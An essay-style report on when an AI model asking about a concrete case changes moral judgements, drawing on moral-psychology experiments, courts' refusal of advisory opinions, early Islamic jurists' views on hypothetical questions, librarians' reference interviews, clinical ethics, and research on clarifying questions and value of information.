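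Doctors show a similar pattern when charity isn't involved. *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity* cites research by Redelmeier and Tversky (1990) in which doctors deciding about an individual patient recommended more attentive care, such as extra low-cost tests and in-person visits, than doctors setting a policy for patients in general. The doctors considering one patient may have noticed needs that the others forgot, or they may have ignored the cost of doing the same for everyone, and the difference in recommendations isn't enough to tell which.

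### Thinking about how and thinking about why

All these experiments changed what people read. Researchers can also keep the story the same and change only how people think about it. According to construal level theory, people can picture the same event at different levels of abstraction. At a high level they attend to its general features and purpose, and at a low level to its details and how it is done. People move towards the high level, according to the theory, when an event is distant from them in time or space, happens to strangers, or is hypothetical.

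Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008) used the theory to predict that distance makes moral judgements more extreme. They reasoned that moral principles are abstract, so people who think about a distant act will apply the principle and overlook details that might soften their judgement. One of their stories is about a brother and sister who have sex once, use contraception and agree to keep it secret. On this reasoning, people who imagine the act as distant will see only incest, while those who imagine it as near may give the precautions some weight. In their experiments in Israel, people judged distant wrongs more harshly and distant good deeds more favourably than near ones, as predicted.

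Gong and Medin (2012) tried to build on this finding in *Construal levels and moral judgment* but got the opposite result. In their first study, half of 34 students at Northwestern University explained why they would stay healthy, then why that reason mattered, and so on, which encourages abstract thinking. The others explained how they would stay healthy, in increasing detail. Both groups then judged the same four acts: the siblings' incest, cutting up an old flag for cleaning rags, eating a dog that a car had killed, and cheating in an exam. On a scale where 5 was the harshest possible judgement, the "how" group averaged 3.67 and the "why" group 2.55.

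Two more studies gave similar results. One used everyday wrongs, such as leaving a friend who might die of alcohol poisoning, and the other used a different exercise to encourage abstract or concrete thinking. When 32 students judged good deeds, those in the "how" group rated them higher, averaging 4.75 out of 6 compared with 4.03. Concrete thinking seemed to strengthen approval as well as disapproval.

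Gong and Medin then repeated one of the Israeli studies, using a translation of its materials. They asked 36 students to judge acts that would happen either tomorrow or in a year's time. They write that the students judged tomorrow's acts more harshly, but the averages they print are 2.04 for tomorrow and 3.48 for next year, on a scale where higher means harsher, so it is hard to know what they found. Eyal tried two of Gong and Medin's experiments on Israelis. One result leaned towards theirs but was not statistically reliable, and the other experiment showed little effect. Neither pattern is secure, because the American groups were so small.

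Gong and Medin suggest that Israeli and American participants may have treated mitigating details differently. An Israeli participant may have thought that contraception made the siblings' act less bad, while an American one may have dismissed it as a poor excuse. If so, a fact that makes one person's judgement more lenient can leave another's unchanged or even make it harsher, so an assistant could not predict the effect from the fact alone.

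A later review, *Explaining the Complex Effect of Construal Level on Moral and Political Attitudes*, argues that the findings can be reconciled. It notes that people differ in their core values, so thinking abstractly need not push them all the same way. It also suggests that some experiments confused the effect of abstraction with the difference between utilitarian thinking, which looks at consequences, and deontological thinking, which looks at duties. Finally, asking people "why" may affect them differently from asking them to imagine next year. These suggestions are all plausible, but together they leave no simple rule that concrete thinking makes people kinder, harsher or more accurate.

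### Why the two answers differ

Nichols and Knobe lean towards the view that strong emotion interferes with judgement. On this account, most of their students believed that nobody in Universe A could be fully responsible, but their horror at Bill's crime kept them from applying that belief. Nichols and Knobe don't think all emotion distorts judgement. Someone judging which poems are moving must rely on her feelings about the poems, but if her best friend wrote one, her feelings about the friend may mislead her.

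An experiment by Lerner and colleagues shows that anger about one event can distort people's judgment of another. Some participants watched a video of a bully beating up a teenager, and others watched a video of abstract figures. Afterwards, in what seemed to be a separate study, the people who had seen the bully held careless strangers more responsible for accidents that had nothing to do with him.

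But emotion can't explain everything. Mandelbaum and Ripley describe a study by Cova and colleagues of patients with a form of dementia that severely blunts emotion. These patients answered Nichols and Knobe's questions the same way as healthy people. Small and colleagues' first experiment is also hard to explain by emotion, because people who read about Rokia did not report reliably stronger feelings than people who read the figures. Their feelings did predict how much they gave better than the other group's did, which might mean that a picture of one child makes people act on sympathy they would have felt anyway.

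Perhaps the general question misleads people. The description of Universe A mentions only one decision, John's choice of lunch, so a student who said that nobody there could be fully responsible may not have been thinking of murder. Nichols and Knobe discuss the possibility that people show what they understand about blame when they react to particular wrongs. People may recognise responsibility when they see it but have a poor theory of it, just as most people speak grammatically but would struggle to state the rules of syntax. People with certain emotional deficits also sometimes give bizarre answers to moral questions, which suggests that a person without feelings would not judge especially well.

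Still, a reaction to a particular case can be wrong even if it is unavoidable. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after the viewer has measured them. Bill's guilt might be a moral illusion of this kind. Nichols and Knobe think their evidence favours the view that emotion distorts judgement, mainly because of the tax cheat case, but they say that no single experiment will settle the question.

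Mandelbaum and Ripley think concreteness matters only because it reveals that something has gone wrong. They propose that people unconsciously believe some agent is responsible whenever something violates a norm. The general question about Universe A mentions no violation, so students reason from determinism and conclude nobody is responsible. Bill's murders activate the unconscious belief, which conflicts with what the students think about determinism. They relieve the resulting discomfort by giving up the belief they use less often. A story about a woman slowly buttering her bread in the hallway at midday would be very concrete, but Mandelbaum and Ripley doubt it would make anyone think of blame.

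On their theory, the general and concrete versions of a question often differ in content. In an experiment they ran with De Brigard, some people read that a neurological condition had caused a man called Dennis "to behave in certain ways", and others read that it had caused him to rape women. The second group held Dennis more responsible. The two groups were answering different questions, because the first group didn't know what he had done.

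Reuter (2012), in *The Abstract/Concrete Paradox in Moral Psychology*, goes further and argues that researchers have unknowingly studied several distinct phenomena under one name, and that the conflicts they report are only apparent. If he is right, the experiments give little reason to think that people's moral reactions are often mistaken. This seems to describe Dennis well, and perhaps Maria. It fits Bill less well, since someone who says that nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible has already said that Bill can't be.

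It also does not easily explain the results of a game that Small and Loewenstein ran in 2005. Players in groups of ten could keep some money or give it up to benefit the others. Those who gave it up could then pay to punish one of the players who had kept theirs, identified only by a number drawn at random. Some chose the punishment before drawing the number and others chose it afterwards. Those who drew first chose harsher punishments, although they learned nothing from the number about who the person was or what he had done. Mandelbaum and Ripley reply that, before the draw, punishers were still thinking of everyone who had kept the money, so keeping it looked less like a violation. That may be true, but it still means that people can punish more harshly without learning any new fact about the person they are punishing.

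One explanation therefore seems unlikely to cover every experiment. An assistant that asks about the case has helped the user if her judgement changes because she has learned what Dennis did. But if it changes because she now has a number or a name to be angry with, the assistant would have done better to remind her of what she thinks in general.

### One case and the rule for everyone

Participants in the experiments on blame judge one person. Judges in common-law countries often have a harder task, because their decision in one dispute also sets a rule for later ones. Many lawyers see an advantage in making rules this way, since a real dispute shows the judge how a rule would affect actual people. The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer questioned this view in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006).

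Schauer's argument starts from the fact that a rule covers a class of cases, while the judge has only one in front of her. She can choose a good rule only if she has a fair idea of what the rest are like. But people tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. The dispute she has just spent weeks on is the easiest example to think of, so she is likely to assume future disputes will resemble it. If that dispute is unusual, she will make a rule that suits it but fits the others badly.

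Almeida and Struchiner describe Schauer's account of a "selection effect", in which only the hardest cases, those where the facts are in serious dispute or the law is unclear, reach the higher courts. A judge who sees only these cases sees an unrepresentative sample, even if she remembers all of them perfectly.

A woman whose terminally ill father has asked her to help him die might ask an assistant whether euthanasia should be legal. She may describe a man who is clear-headed, in constant pain and surrounded by people who love him. Even if her account is accurate, it could be a poor guide to what the law should be, because the law would also cover patients who are depressed or whose relatives are tired of looking after them. The assistant therefore risks making Schauer's mistake if it asks about her father before answering. If she wants to know what she herself should do, Schauer's argument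 is no reason to ignore her father's situation.

People who make rules without any case in front of them have blind spots too. Jeffrey Rachlinski, another American legal scholar, argued in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006) that courts and legislatures each make characteristic errors because of how they look at a problem. A legislator drafting a law on assisted dying may require patients to take the drug themselves, as a safeguard, and never think of a patient who can't swallow. One visit to a hospice might have shown her the problem. She also has to imagine somebody when she thinks about patients, and that person may be no more typical than the litigant in front of a judge.

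Looking at several contrasting cases is an obvious remedy for both kinds of error. Almeida and Struchiner discuss a version called joint evaluation, in which people consider the abstract and concrete forms of an issue together. This may well make decisions more consistent, but people can become consistent by changing either their abstract answer or their concrete one. The donors who saw Rokia together with the figures gave little more than those who saw the figures alone. They had more information about the famine than anyone else in the experiment, but it is hard to argue that they responded best.

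### What would count as judging better

To show that concrete cases improve judgement, an experimenter has to know which judgements are right. That is sometimes possible in medicine, and each of Huang and colleagues' patient cases had a correct answer. The cases of Bill and Maria have no known correct answer, so experimenters can show that people contradict each other or themselves, but not which of the conflicting judgements should be given up.

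Nichols and Knobe told 19 people about the conflicting results and asked them to choose between the general claim that nobody in Universe A can be morally responsible and the particular claim that Bill is. Ten chose the general claim and nine chose the claim about Bill. The sample is tiny, but it shows no sign that people trust their reaction to the concrete case more than their general judgment.

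These studies show that a concrete case changes what people think, but none shows that it improves their judgment. They neither strengthen nor weaken the philosophers' reasons for wanting details, because those reasons were about facts that bear on the verdict, and the experiments often added other things as well. One way to tell whether a detail bears on the verdict is to ask whether it would still matter if it were true of a stranger. An exam result would, and so would the fact that a friend gave up her flat because she believed a lie, but the friend's name or the name of a girl in Mali would not. An assistant that wants only the relevant facts could therefore ask the man "What did your friend do because she believed you?" instead of just inviting him to tell the whole story.

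## How do courts, librarians, clinical ethicists and religious jurists treat general questions?

Several professions developed ways of handling general questions long before there were AI assistants. Judges and religious jurists had to decide whether to answer when no actual case depended on the answer. Clinical ethicists, who advise on moral problems in medical treatment, and librarians usually had to find out what need or decision had prompted the question.

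### Courts that wait for a dispute

In 1793 President George Washington wanted the US Supreme Court's advice on legal questions about relations with France. The letter inviting the judges to advise him, reprinted in *Article 3, Section 2, Clause 1* of The Founders' Constitution, proposed to send them "the abstract questions which have already occurred, or may soon occur". They declined, and federal courts have refused ever since to give advisory opinions, which explain the law without deciding a case. Other courts have given them. According to Chicago-Kent College of Law, England's highest judges advised the monarch and the House of Lords. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013), in *John Jay, Letter to George Washington on Advisory Opinions*, note that in some New England states the executive can ask state supreme court judges about bills or about actions it is considering.

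A court that waits for a dispute has real facts and two opponents who each have a reason to point out what the other left out. It also avoids committing itself early. Law & Liberty's *Debating Advisory Capacity for Courts* describes a common objection to advisory opinions, that judges who advise without a case prejudge issues they may later have to decide in a binding ruling. This objection hardly applies to an assistant, which binds nobody and can give a different answer a minute later. Real facts would help an assistant, although the Brazilian experiments suggest that a vivid case can also sway a judge. The missing opponent is a more serious problem. A court would hear from both the man who hid his savings and his friend, but an assistant hears only his account, so a general answer at least avoids passing judgement on her.

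### "Has this happened?"

Some early Muslim authorities also wanted an actual case before they would answer a question about religious law. In Tohed's *Hadith 124*, an online translation of a report that al-Darimi collected in the ninth century, Zayd ibn Thabit, a companion of the Prophet Muhammad, responds to a question by asking whether the thing has happened. If it has, he tells people what he knows and thinks, and if not, he tells them to leave the question until it does. Ammar ibn Yasir, another companion, does the same in Tohed's *Hadith 125*, and promises to take the trouble to work out an answer if the case arises. In Tohed's *Hadith 126*, the caliph Umar goes further and condemns anyone who asks about what has not happened, saying that God has already made clear what will happen.

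These reports vary in reliability. The scholar who passed on the story about Zayd said only that it had reached him, while a modern editor considers Umar's remark to have a sound chain of transmission. Even the weaker reports show how later Muslims thought a careful scholar should behave.

One report in Hadith Unlocked's *Introduction* describes people evading the rule. Someone asked Ibn Abbas, a cousin of the Prophet, about a man who reached a second Ramadan, apparently without having made up the fasts he missed in the first. Ibn Abbas asked whether this had happened, heard that it had not, and told the questioner to leave the trouble alone until it came. The questioner and his friends then sent a man to claim that it had happened. Ibn Abbas told him that the penalty was to feed thirty poor people, one for each day.

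Ibn Abbas didn't need to know whether the case had happened to work out the ruling. He needed to know only to decide whether to give one. An assistant that refused general questions until the user described a personal case would be even easier to fool, since a student writing an essay on honesty could invent a friend and a lie in one sentence. She would then get advice about the invented situation instead of the account of honesty she wanted.

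Abu Hanifa, who died in 767, made hypothetical questions the basis of his teaching in the Iraqi town of Kufa. Kılıç's (2021) study of this method, *Ebû Hanîfe'nin Hukuk Düşüncesinde Farazî Fıkıh*, retells his encounter with Qatada, a visiting scholar who had offered to answer anything about what is permitted and forbidden. Abu Hanifa described a woman whose husband has been missing for years. She believes he is dead and remarries, and then he comes back. Abu Hanifa asked what happens to the dower, the payment her second husband made to her on marriage. Qatada asked whether this had happened, heard that it hadn't, and demanded to know why anyone would ask. Abu Hanifa replied that people should prepare for trouble before it arrives, so that they know how to deal with it.

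Kılıç gives further reasons for ruling on invented cases. A judge can act quickly if a ruling already exists when the case comes up, and students get practice. Alqama, an earlier teacher in Kufa, told a pupil who wanted to learn inheritance law to imagine that his neighbours had died and divide up their estates.

Hypothetical cases can also expose a contradiction. *The Questions of Abū Hanīfa* (Hanif, 2020) recounts how Abu Yusuf, one of Abu Hanifa's students, asked a judge whether a slave with two owners becomes free if one of them frees him. The judge said no, because that would harm the other owner. Abu Yusuf then asked what would happen if the second owner freed him too, and the judge said that this release was valid. Abu Yusuf pointed out that if the first release had no effect, the man still had two owners when the second owner freed him, so the second release should have failed for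 the same reason. The judge had no reply. An assistant could test a user's general beliefs about lying in the same way.

After Abu Yusuf left to start his own teaching circle, Abu Hanifa sent a man to ask him another such question. A customer gives a garment to a bleacher, who denies having it when the customer comes to collect it but later hands it over, bleached. Does the bleacher deserve his wage? Abu Yusuf said yes, and the man told him he was wrong. He then said no, and was wrong again. Abu Hanifa answered that the bleacher deserves the wage only if he bleached the garment before he decided to keep it, because he was then working for its owner and not for himself.

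Only a conditional answer is correct here, because the question doesn't specify when the bleacher did the work. The customer may not know either, so asking him first could leave him with no answer. If he is told the condition, he knows what to ask the bleacher. An assistant will often face the same problem, because many of the facts that matter in a quarrel are known only to the other person.

Hanif explains that critics accused the Kufan jurists of taking on too many questions, many of which had no practical use. Kılıç quotes a saying that Abu Hanifa knew less than anyone about what had happened and more than anyone about what had not. Al-Sha'bi, a scholar in Kufa, complained that Abu Hanifa's teacher and that teacher's students had put him off going to the mosque with their habit of starting questions with "What would you say if...?" The scholars of Medina avoided ruling on cases that might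 never arise because they thought it a grave responsibility to give a religious ruling from their own opinion.

Their worry applies less strongly to an assistant, which doesn't speak for God, but a user may still act on a general answer in a case it doesn't fit. Ammar's reason, that working out a ruling takes trouble, applies much less, because an assistant can answer a hypothetical question in seconds. Abu Hanifa's reason for preparing in advance gets stronger as more people ask. His students, above all al-Shaybani, recorded his rulings in books that reached jurists across the Muslim world, including those of rival schools. An assistant's stock answer about teenagers' messages may reach far more people, so its likely exceptions are worth working out before any particular parent asks. Kılıç reports that criticism of Abu Hanifa's hypothetical cases largely gave way to praise after the second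 Islamic century, once other schools were using them too.

Dawud al-Ta'i, a student of Abu Hanifa who had given up legal debate for a life of worship, answered only some of the questions that al-Shaybani used to bring him. He answered when he thought al-Shaybani needed the answer for his own religious practice, but if he thought the circle had invented the question, he smiled and said that he had other things to attend to. Hanif warns that individual anecdotes like this are hard to verify. If this one is true, Dawud could tell the difference because he knew his visitor and the kind of question his circle liked, while an assistant reading a single typed sentence usually can't.

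### What librarians ask instead of "why"

Librarians normally accept questions that don't arise from an actual event, but they often need to know more than the reader has told them, and they find it out in a conversation called the reference interview. In the classic account, *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), Robert Taylor argued that a need for information passes through four levels by the time a librarian hears about it. At the "visceral" level the need is real but the person can't express it. At the "conscious" level she can describe it to herself, and at the "formalized" level she can state it properly. The "compromised" need is the question she asks, in a form she thinks the library can handle.

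A parent might feel uneasy about her son in a way she can't put into words. She then notices that he has stopped talking at meals and hides his phone. Now she has a definite question, whether she may read his messages to find out if somebody is threatening him. But she types "Is it wrong to read a teenager's private messages?", perhaps because she assumes that a machine deals in general questions. On Taylor's account, the abstract wording tells the assistant little about what she needs. However, library users had a strong reason to reword their questions to fit the catalogue, and people have less reason to do so with an assistant that understands ordinary sentences. The parent may also have left her son out on purpose, because she doesn't want to discuss him.

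Taylor listed five things for the librarian to establish: the subject, the reader's motive, her personal characteristics, how the question relates to the library's filing system, and what sort of answer she expects or would accept. The filing system has no obvious counterpart in a chat. The sort of answer matters a great deal, because the student wants arguments to compare and the parent wants to know whether to pick up the phone tonight. But Taylor may have made hidden needs look more common than they are. He deliberately studied special libraries, where needs are often complex, as a later commentary on *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* points out.

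Research in ordinary libraries suggests that many readers mean just what they say. Living in the Library World (2010), a librarianship blog, cites earlier studies, one of them on public libraries, for an estimate that about 50% of initial queries require a reference interview. A librarian who interviewed everybody would therefore waste many people's time. The estimate doesn't measure how often librarians clarify queries or how often readers leave with what they came for. It also covers library queries of every kind, so the share could be quite different for moral questions.

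*Are We Getting Warmer?* (Radford and Connaway, 2007), a study of how librarians clarify queries in online chat, includes an exchange with a user who can't find a legal form called a writ of execution. The librarian replies with the form's number and a link. Such a writ enforces a court's judgement, often by seizing property, but the librarian can find the form without knowing whose property might be seized.

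When librarians need to know more, the obvious question, "Why do you want this information?", often fails. *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview* (1997), by Patricia Dewdney and Gillian Michell, explains that the question is ambiguous and can produce unhelpful or even hostile replies. The librarian wants to know what would help, but the patron may think she has to justify herself. A parent who asks about a teenager's messages would be especially likely to take it that way. One of the two remedies Dewdney and Michell recommend is to put the question in context, which an assistant could do by saying, "The answer depends a lot on the child's age and on any danger, so may I ask about those?"

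The other remedy is neutral questioning, which Dervin and Dewdney (1986) describe in *Neutral questioning* and base on Brenda Dervin's research into how people look for information. In Dervin's model, a person in a particular situation finds a gap in their understanding and wants to use information to get past it. The librarian asks about the situation, the gap or the intended use of the information. Lin (2010), in *Neutral Questioning*, says that such open questions let readers express their needs freely, while the focus on those three elements keeps the librarian in control of the conversation. One of Radford and Connaway's examples is "How are you hoping to use this information?"

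When someone asks an abstract question, an assistant can ask how she hopes to use the answer without assuming that a real case lies behind it. A parent can then talk about her son, and a student can say that she is writing an essay. Asking "Has something happened that worries you?" would treat both as worried parents, and the student would have to correct the guess. But an open question takes more effort to answer than a yes-or-no one, and the reply may still leave out the fact that matters.

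Dewdney tested neutral questioning in a field experiment with 24 reference librarians, comparing it with training in counselling skills and with no training. Library users rated their satisfaction, and experts rated transcripts of the interviews. The librarians who used neutral questioning were better at finding useful information for users. This is encouraging, but 24 librarians are very few to divide among three conditions, and it is easier to check whether a book is useful than whether moral advice is good.

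### Four topics at the bedside

Clinical ethicists ask for much more information before they recommend anything. Albert Jonsen, who helped to revive casuistry, devised the best-known method with the physician Mark Siegler and the lawyer and philosopher William Winslade. They divide the facts of every case into the same four topics: medical indications, patient preferences, quality of life and contextual features. In the University of Washington's *Introduction to Clinical Ethics, 4th edition*, they claim that nobody can discuss a case adequately without referring to all four. Each topic also draws attention to the moral principles that bear on it.

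Suppose a clinical ethicist meets the woman whose father has asked her to help him die. The ethicist would gather facts on four topics. Medical indications include what illness he has, whether it is reversible or terminal, and how treatment and nursing could still benefit him. Patient preferences include whether he has the capacity to decide and understands the benefits and risks of what his doctors recommend. The quality-of-life checklist in the Medical University of Innsbruck's *'4-Box Method' for Clinical Decision-making* includes whether there are plans for comfort and palliative care. Contextual features include family, money, religion, the law, and conflicts of interest among the staff. The recommendation could change if nobody has yet tried to control his pain properly.

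The method also includes ways to get facts that the patient cannot supply. For a patient who lacks capacity, the chart in USUHS's *"4 Box" Approach to Complicated Clinical Ethical Questions* (2021), from the US military's medical university, directs staff to any preferences he expressed earlier and to the right person to decide for him. Hospital staff can also examine him, read his records and talk to his relatives separately. An assistant can ask the daughter the same questions, but it gets only her answers, and she may not know what the doctors have told her father.

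An assistant can still use the topics as a checklist, since a user in distress will probably describe her father's suffering but may not think to mention the law. The method is less useful when someone asks whether euthanasia should be legal, because it starts from a patient and treats the law as one of the facts of the case.

The full list would also be far too long for a chat. The University of Washington's *The Four Box Model* (2017) shows that the eighth edition has ten numbered questions on contextual features alone. Hospital staff have good reason to go through them all before acting, because they may not be able to undo what they do. An assistant can give the daughter a first answer and revise it when she replies, so it has less need to collect everything beforehand. It could tell her straight away that helping a relative to die is a serious crime in many countries, then ask where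 she lives and whether a doctor has talked to her father about his pain.

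## How can an assistant tell which missing facts matter?

Clinical ethicists can use a list of topics that experts drew up for one kind of decision. People ask AI assistants about everything from white lies to wars, so an assistant needs a more general way to tell which missing facts could change its answer and whether any are worth asking for.

Adding words to a question often changes the answer, but the added words don't always supply a missing fact. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) asked 29 students to answer yes or no to 117 moral questions. Some were about bare actions, such as killing, and others about longer phrases, such as killing time. The extra words made a significant difference, but some of them changed which act the question was about, since killing time isn't a kind of killing. An assistant needs to find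 details that change the verdict without changing the act, such as the reason for a lie.

### Questions that could flip a verdict

Pyatkin and colleagues introduced the task of generating such questions for moral situations. Their system, ClarifyDelphi, builds on Delphi, a model that rates a short description of an action as bad, ok or good. Delphi's developers trained it on 1.7 million examples of what people generally find acceptable.

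For the situation "lying to a friend", one model proposes a question during training, such as "Why did you lie to your friend?" Another model makes up two answers, one that would strengthen the usual verdict ("to get her money") and one that would weaken it ("to save her life"). A filter removes answers that contradict the situation or merely repeat it. The system merges each remaining answer with the situation and passes the result to Delphi, which gives a probability for each of its three verdicts. The question model gets a larger reward when the two sets of probabilities are further apart, so it learns to ask questions whose answers make a large difference to the probabilities. After training, the user supplies the real answer.

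The reward is a standard measure of distance, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are Delphi's probabilities under the two answers, and *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, then

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*)

where KL(*P*‖*M*) is the sum of *P* × log(*P*/*M*) over the three verdicts. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

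As an invented example, suppose Delphi rates offering someone coffee as bad, ok or good with probabilities of 5%, 15% and 80% if the person is a colleague, and 90%, 8% and 2% if the person is a toddler. The divergence is about 0.68, so "Who did you offer it to?" gets a large reward. If the probabilities are 10%, 20% and 70% in the morning and 10%, 25% and 65% in the evening, the divergence is about 0.003, so "When did you offer it?" gets almost no reward.

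To get initial examples for the question model, Pyatkin and colleagues showed crowd workers 6,425 situations and asked what they would want to know if a colleague asked them for advice. Five workers wrote a question about each situation. More than one of them wrote exactly the same question in only 10% of situations, but this understates their agreement. For "tipping people decently", three of the five asked in different words whether the service was good. To train the model that makes up answers, the researchers generated about 80,000 further examples with GPT-3, an early large language model, from an existing collection of facts that strengthen or weaken moral judgements.

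In a test on 500 new situations, crowd workers judged each situation and said whether they could think of one answer to the question that would support their judgement and another that would reverse it. ClarifyDelphi's questions scored 0.44 for having both kinds of answer. The same question model without the reward scored 0.34, and a system that always asked a "why" question scored 0.37. The reward helped, but a simple "why" did nearly as well, which suggests that motives often decide moral verdicts. However, Dewdney and Michell warned librarians about asking "why".

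Another result suggests that a model's own verdicts are a poor guide to which facts matter. Pyatkin and colleagues built a rival system that wrote 14 questions for each situation and chose the one whose answers changed Delphi's verdict the most. Its answers reversed the verdict 33% of the time, compared with 25% for ClarifyDelphi, but people gave its questions a score of only 0.35. A question can therefore change a model's verdict a lot without having much effect on what people think. Most of the crowd workers who supplied the data lived in the United States, and people elsewhere might have found other facts important.

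The researchers limited conversations to three rounds because after that the system merged answers badly and asked repetitive questions. They found that the first two questions usually brought out the most important facts.

### Listing facts and knowing when to stop

Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, built on this work but left out the questions. Their model takes an action and produces circumstances that make it more or less acceptable, with a reason for each. For example, setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable in a field of dry grass, because a fire there could burn out of control. They used examples from GPT-3 to train a much smaller model. The smaller model generated more examples, a filter trained on human ratings removed the bad ones, and they trained the model again on the rest.

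The finished collection gives 578,000 circumstances for 115,000 actions, and people rated 85.9% of a sample as valid. An assistant could use each circumstance as a condition in its answer. But the collection doesn't show how common each circumstance is or how much is at stake, so the assistant would still have to choose among them.

Newer models can produce long lists of considerations without special training. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) re-examines a set of 1,000 dilemmas for which professional philosophers had written detailed guides to what a good analysis should contain. Guides written by models contained at least 2.26 times as many distinct morally relevant considerations as the philosophers' guides. This suggests that assistants are unlikely to run out of things to ask, though a longer list isn't necessarily better.

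Assistants may find it harder to pick out what matters when a story includes irrelevant details. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with members of the public at identifying the morally relevant features of a case and any further information that would help. Nearly 600 people compared the responses in pairs. On 12 published cases, four of the models beat the public at naming useful missing information, and none did worse. The researchers then wrote 12 new cases that mixed relevant features with irrelevant ones. On these, three models did worse than the public at spotting what was relevant, and only Gemini 1.5 Flash stood out for naming missing information. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

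The researchers compared the models with the best human response to each case, which put the models at a disadvantage. But the models were told to look for missing information, which made the task easier. They also date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may do better.

An assistant also has to recognise when it has enough facts to answer. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Asking*, tested this with medical scores, for which the right answer is known. One score, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke. A total of two or more means high risk.

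An 80-year-old with heart failure already has 2 points, so the doctor needs no more facts, even though three of the five are missing. Another patient has high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, and the doctor doesn't know their age or whether they have had a stroke. Only two facts are missing, but the total could be anything from 1 to 4, so the doctor has to ask. In general, the known facts are enough if the lowest and highest possible totals fall on the same side of the threshold.

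Watanabe and colleagues gave models pairs of patients and asked which one's risk was already settled. They then added a relevant fact about the other patient that didn't settle that patient's risk. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 34% to 53%. With as much reasoning as possible, it rose only from 1.7% to 5%, which could be chance. Claude Opus 4.5's error rate still rose from 12.5% to 23.3% at its highest reasoning setting. The models seemed to treat more relevant facts as a sign of having enough.

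Moral verdicts have no agreed points system, so the error rates may not apply to them, but an assistant could make a similar mistake. The man who lied about his savings might write three paragraphs about his daughter's operation and his friend's gambling, and never mention what the friend did because she believed him. An assistant that judged whether it had enough facts by the amount of detail would stop asking too soon.

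### What a fact is worth

ClarifyDelphi's reward depends on how much the verdict would differ between two possible answers to a question, but not on how likely those answers are or how much is at stake. For example, learning that a teenager has joined a terrorist group could change the verdict on whether his mother should read his messages, but this is so unlikely that it would be strange to ask every parent about it.

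Decision theory has a rule that takes all of this into account. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning a fact before deciding. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, and notes that Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé used a version of it in 2018 to rank clarifying questions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, state the rule for AI assistants:

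value of a question = expected value of deciding after the answer − expected value of deciding now

The assistant should ask for a missing fact if the benefit of knowing it outweighs the drawbacks of asking, including the user's time and effort. If several questions pass this test, it should ask the one whose benefit most exceeds its drawbacks.

Suppose a parent wants to know whether to read her teenage son's messages, and the only missing fact is whether he is in danger. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

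| Decision | No danger (probability 0.8) | Danger (probability 0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't read | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Read | −5 | 15 | −1 |

If the assistant has to answer now, "don't read" is better, with an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. If it first finds out whether there is danger, it can advise the parent not to read when there is none and to read when there is, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11. Asking therefore adds 11 − 4 = 7, so the assistant should ask unless the drawbacks of asking amount to 7 or more.

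The value of asking depends on the probability of danger. If only one teenager in a hundred were in danger, "don't read" would almost always be right, and asking would be worth 0.35. Asking is worth most, 10.5, when the probability is 0.3, because reading and not reading then have the same expected value. At 0.5, where the parent is most uncertain whether the teenager is in danger, asking is worth 7.5.

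This is why reducing uncertainty is a poor goal by itself. An assistant might have no idea whether the son's phone was a birthday present, so asking would remove a lot of uncertainty, but the question would be useless because the answer wouldn't affect what his parent should do.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on ambiguous requests for information. With one model, two methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as the value-of-information rule but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a simulated kitchen, where an assistant had to cook while respecting a user's unstated preferences, an assistant using the rule satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, about six percentage points more than one that always asked.

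Language models simulated the users in these experiments, and in the first experiment a language model also scored the answers. Real people may misunderstand a question, ignore it or lose patience.

The rule also depends on accurate estimates. Dong and colleagues tested it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight bookings and online shopping. It did at least as well as the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but did worse in the guessing game when the penalty for asking questions was high. At the highest penalty it scored −0.96, while an assistant that asked nothing scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the rule should stop an assistant from asking questions whose penalty exceeds their expected benefit, so the model probably overestimated how much it would learn. Models may make larger errors with moral questions, because nobody has good figures on how many parents who ask about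 messages have a child in danger.

### Asking or listing the branches

An assistant could give the parent a conditional answer instead of an immediate verdict or a question: "You should read them if your son is in danger, but not otherwise." This would also be worth 11 if every parent knew which condition applied to her. Some won't know, because a worried parent may imagine danger and a trusting one may miss it.

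Suppose parents choose the wrong branch 10% of the time, whether or not there is danger. Without danger, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5. With danger, it is 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × (−20) = 11.5. Weighting these by the probability of each case gives 0.8 × 8.5 + 0.2 × 11.5 = 9.1. That is far better than the 4 from answering "don't read" straight away, and the parent doesn't have to write another message. Asking is better only if the extra exchange reduces the value by less than 1.9.

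Even that overstates the case for asking, because it assumes that the parent's reply is correct. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of AI agents that remember their users' preferences, accounts for wrong replies. Suppose a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, a question adds a loss of *κ* (kappa), and the user's reply is wrong with probability *ε* (epsilon). Asking and following the reply then has an expected loss of *κ* + *ε*. Asking every time is better than never asking if that sum is smaller than the chance of a mistake without asking.

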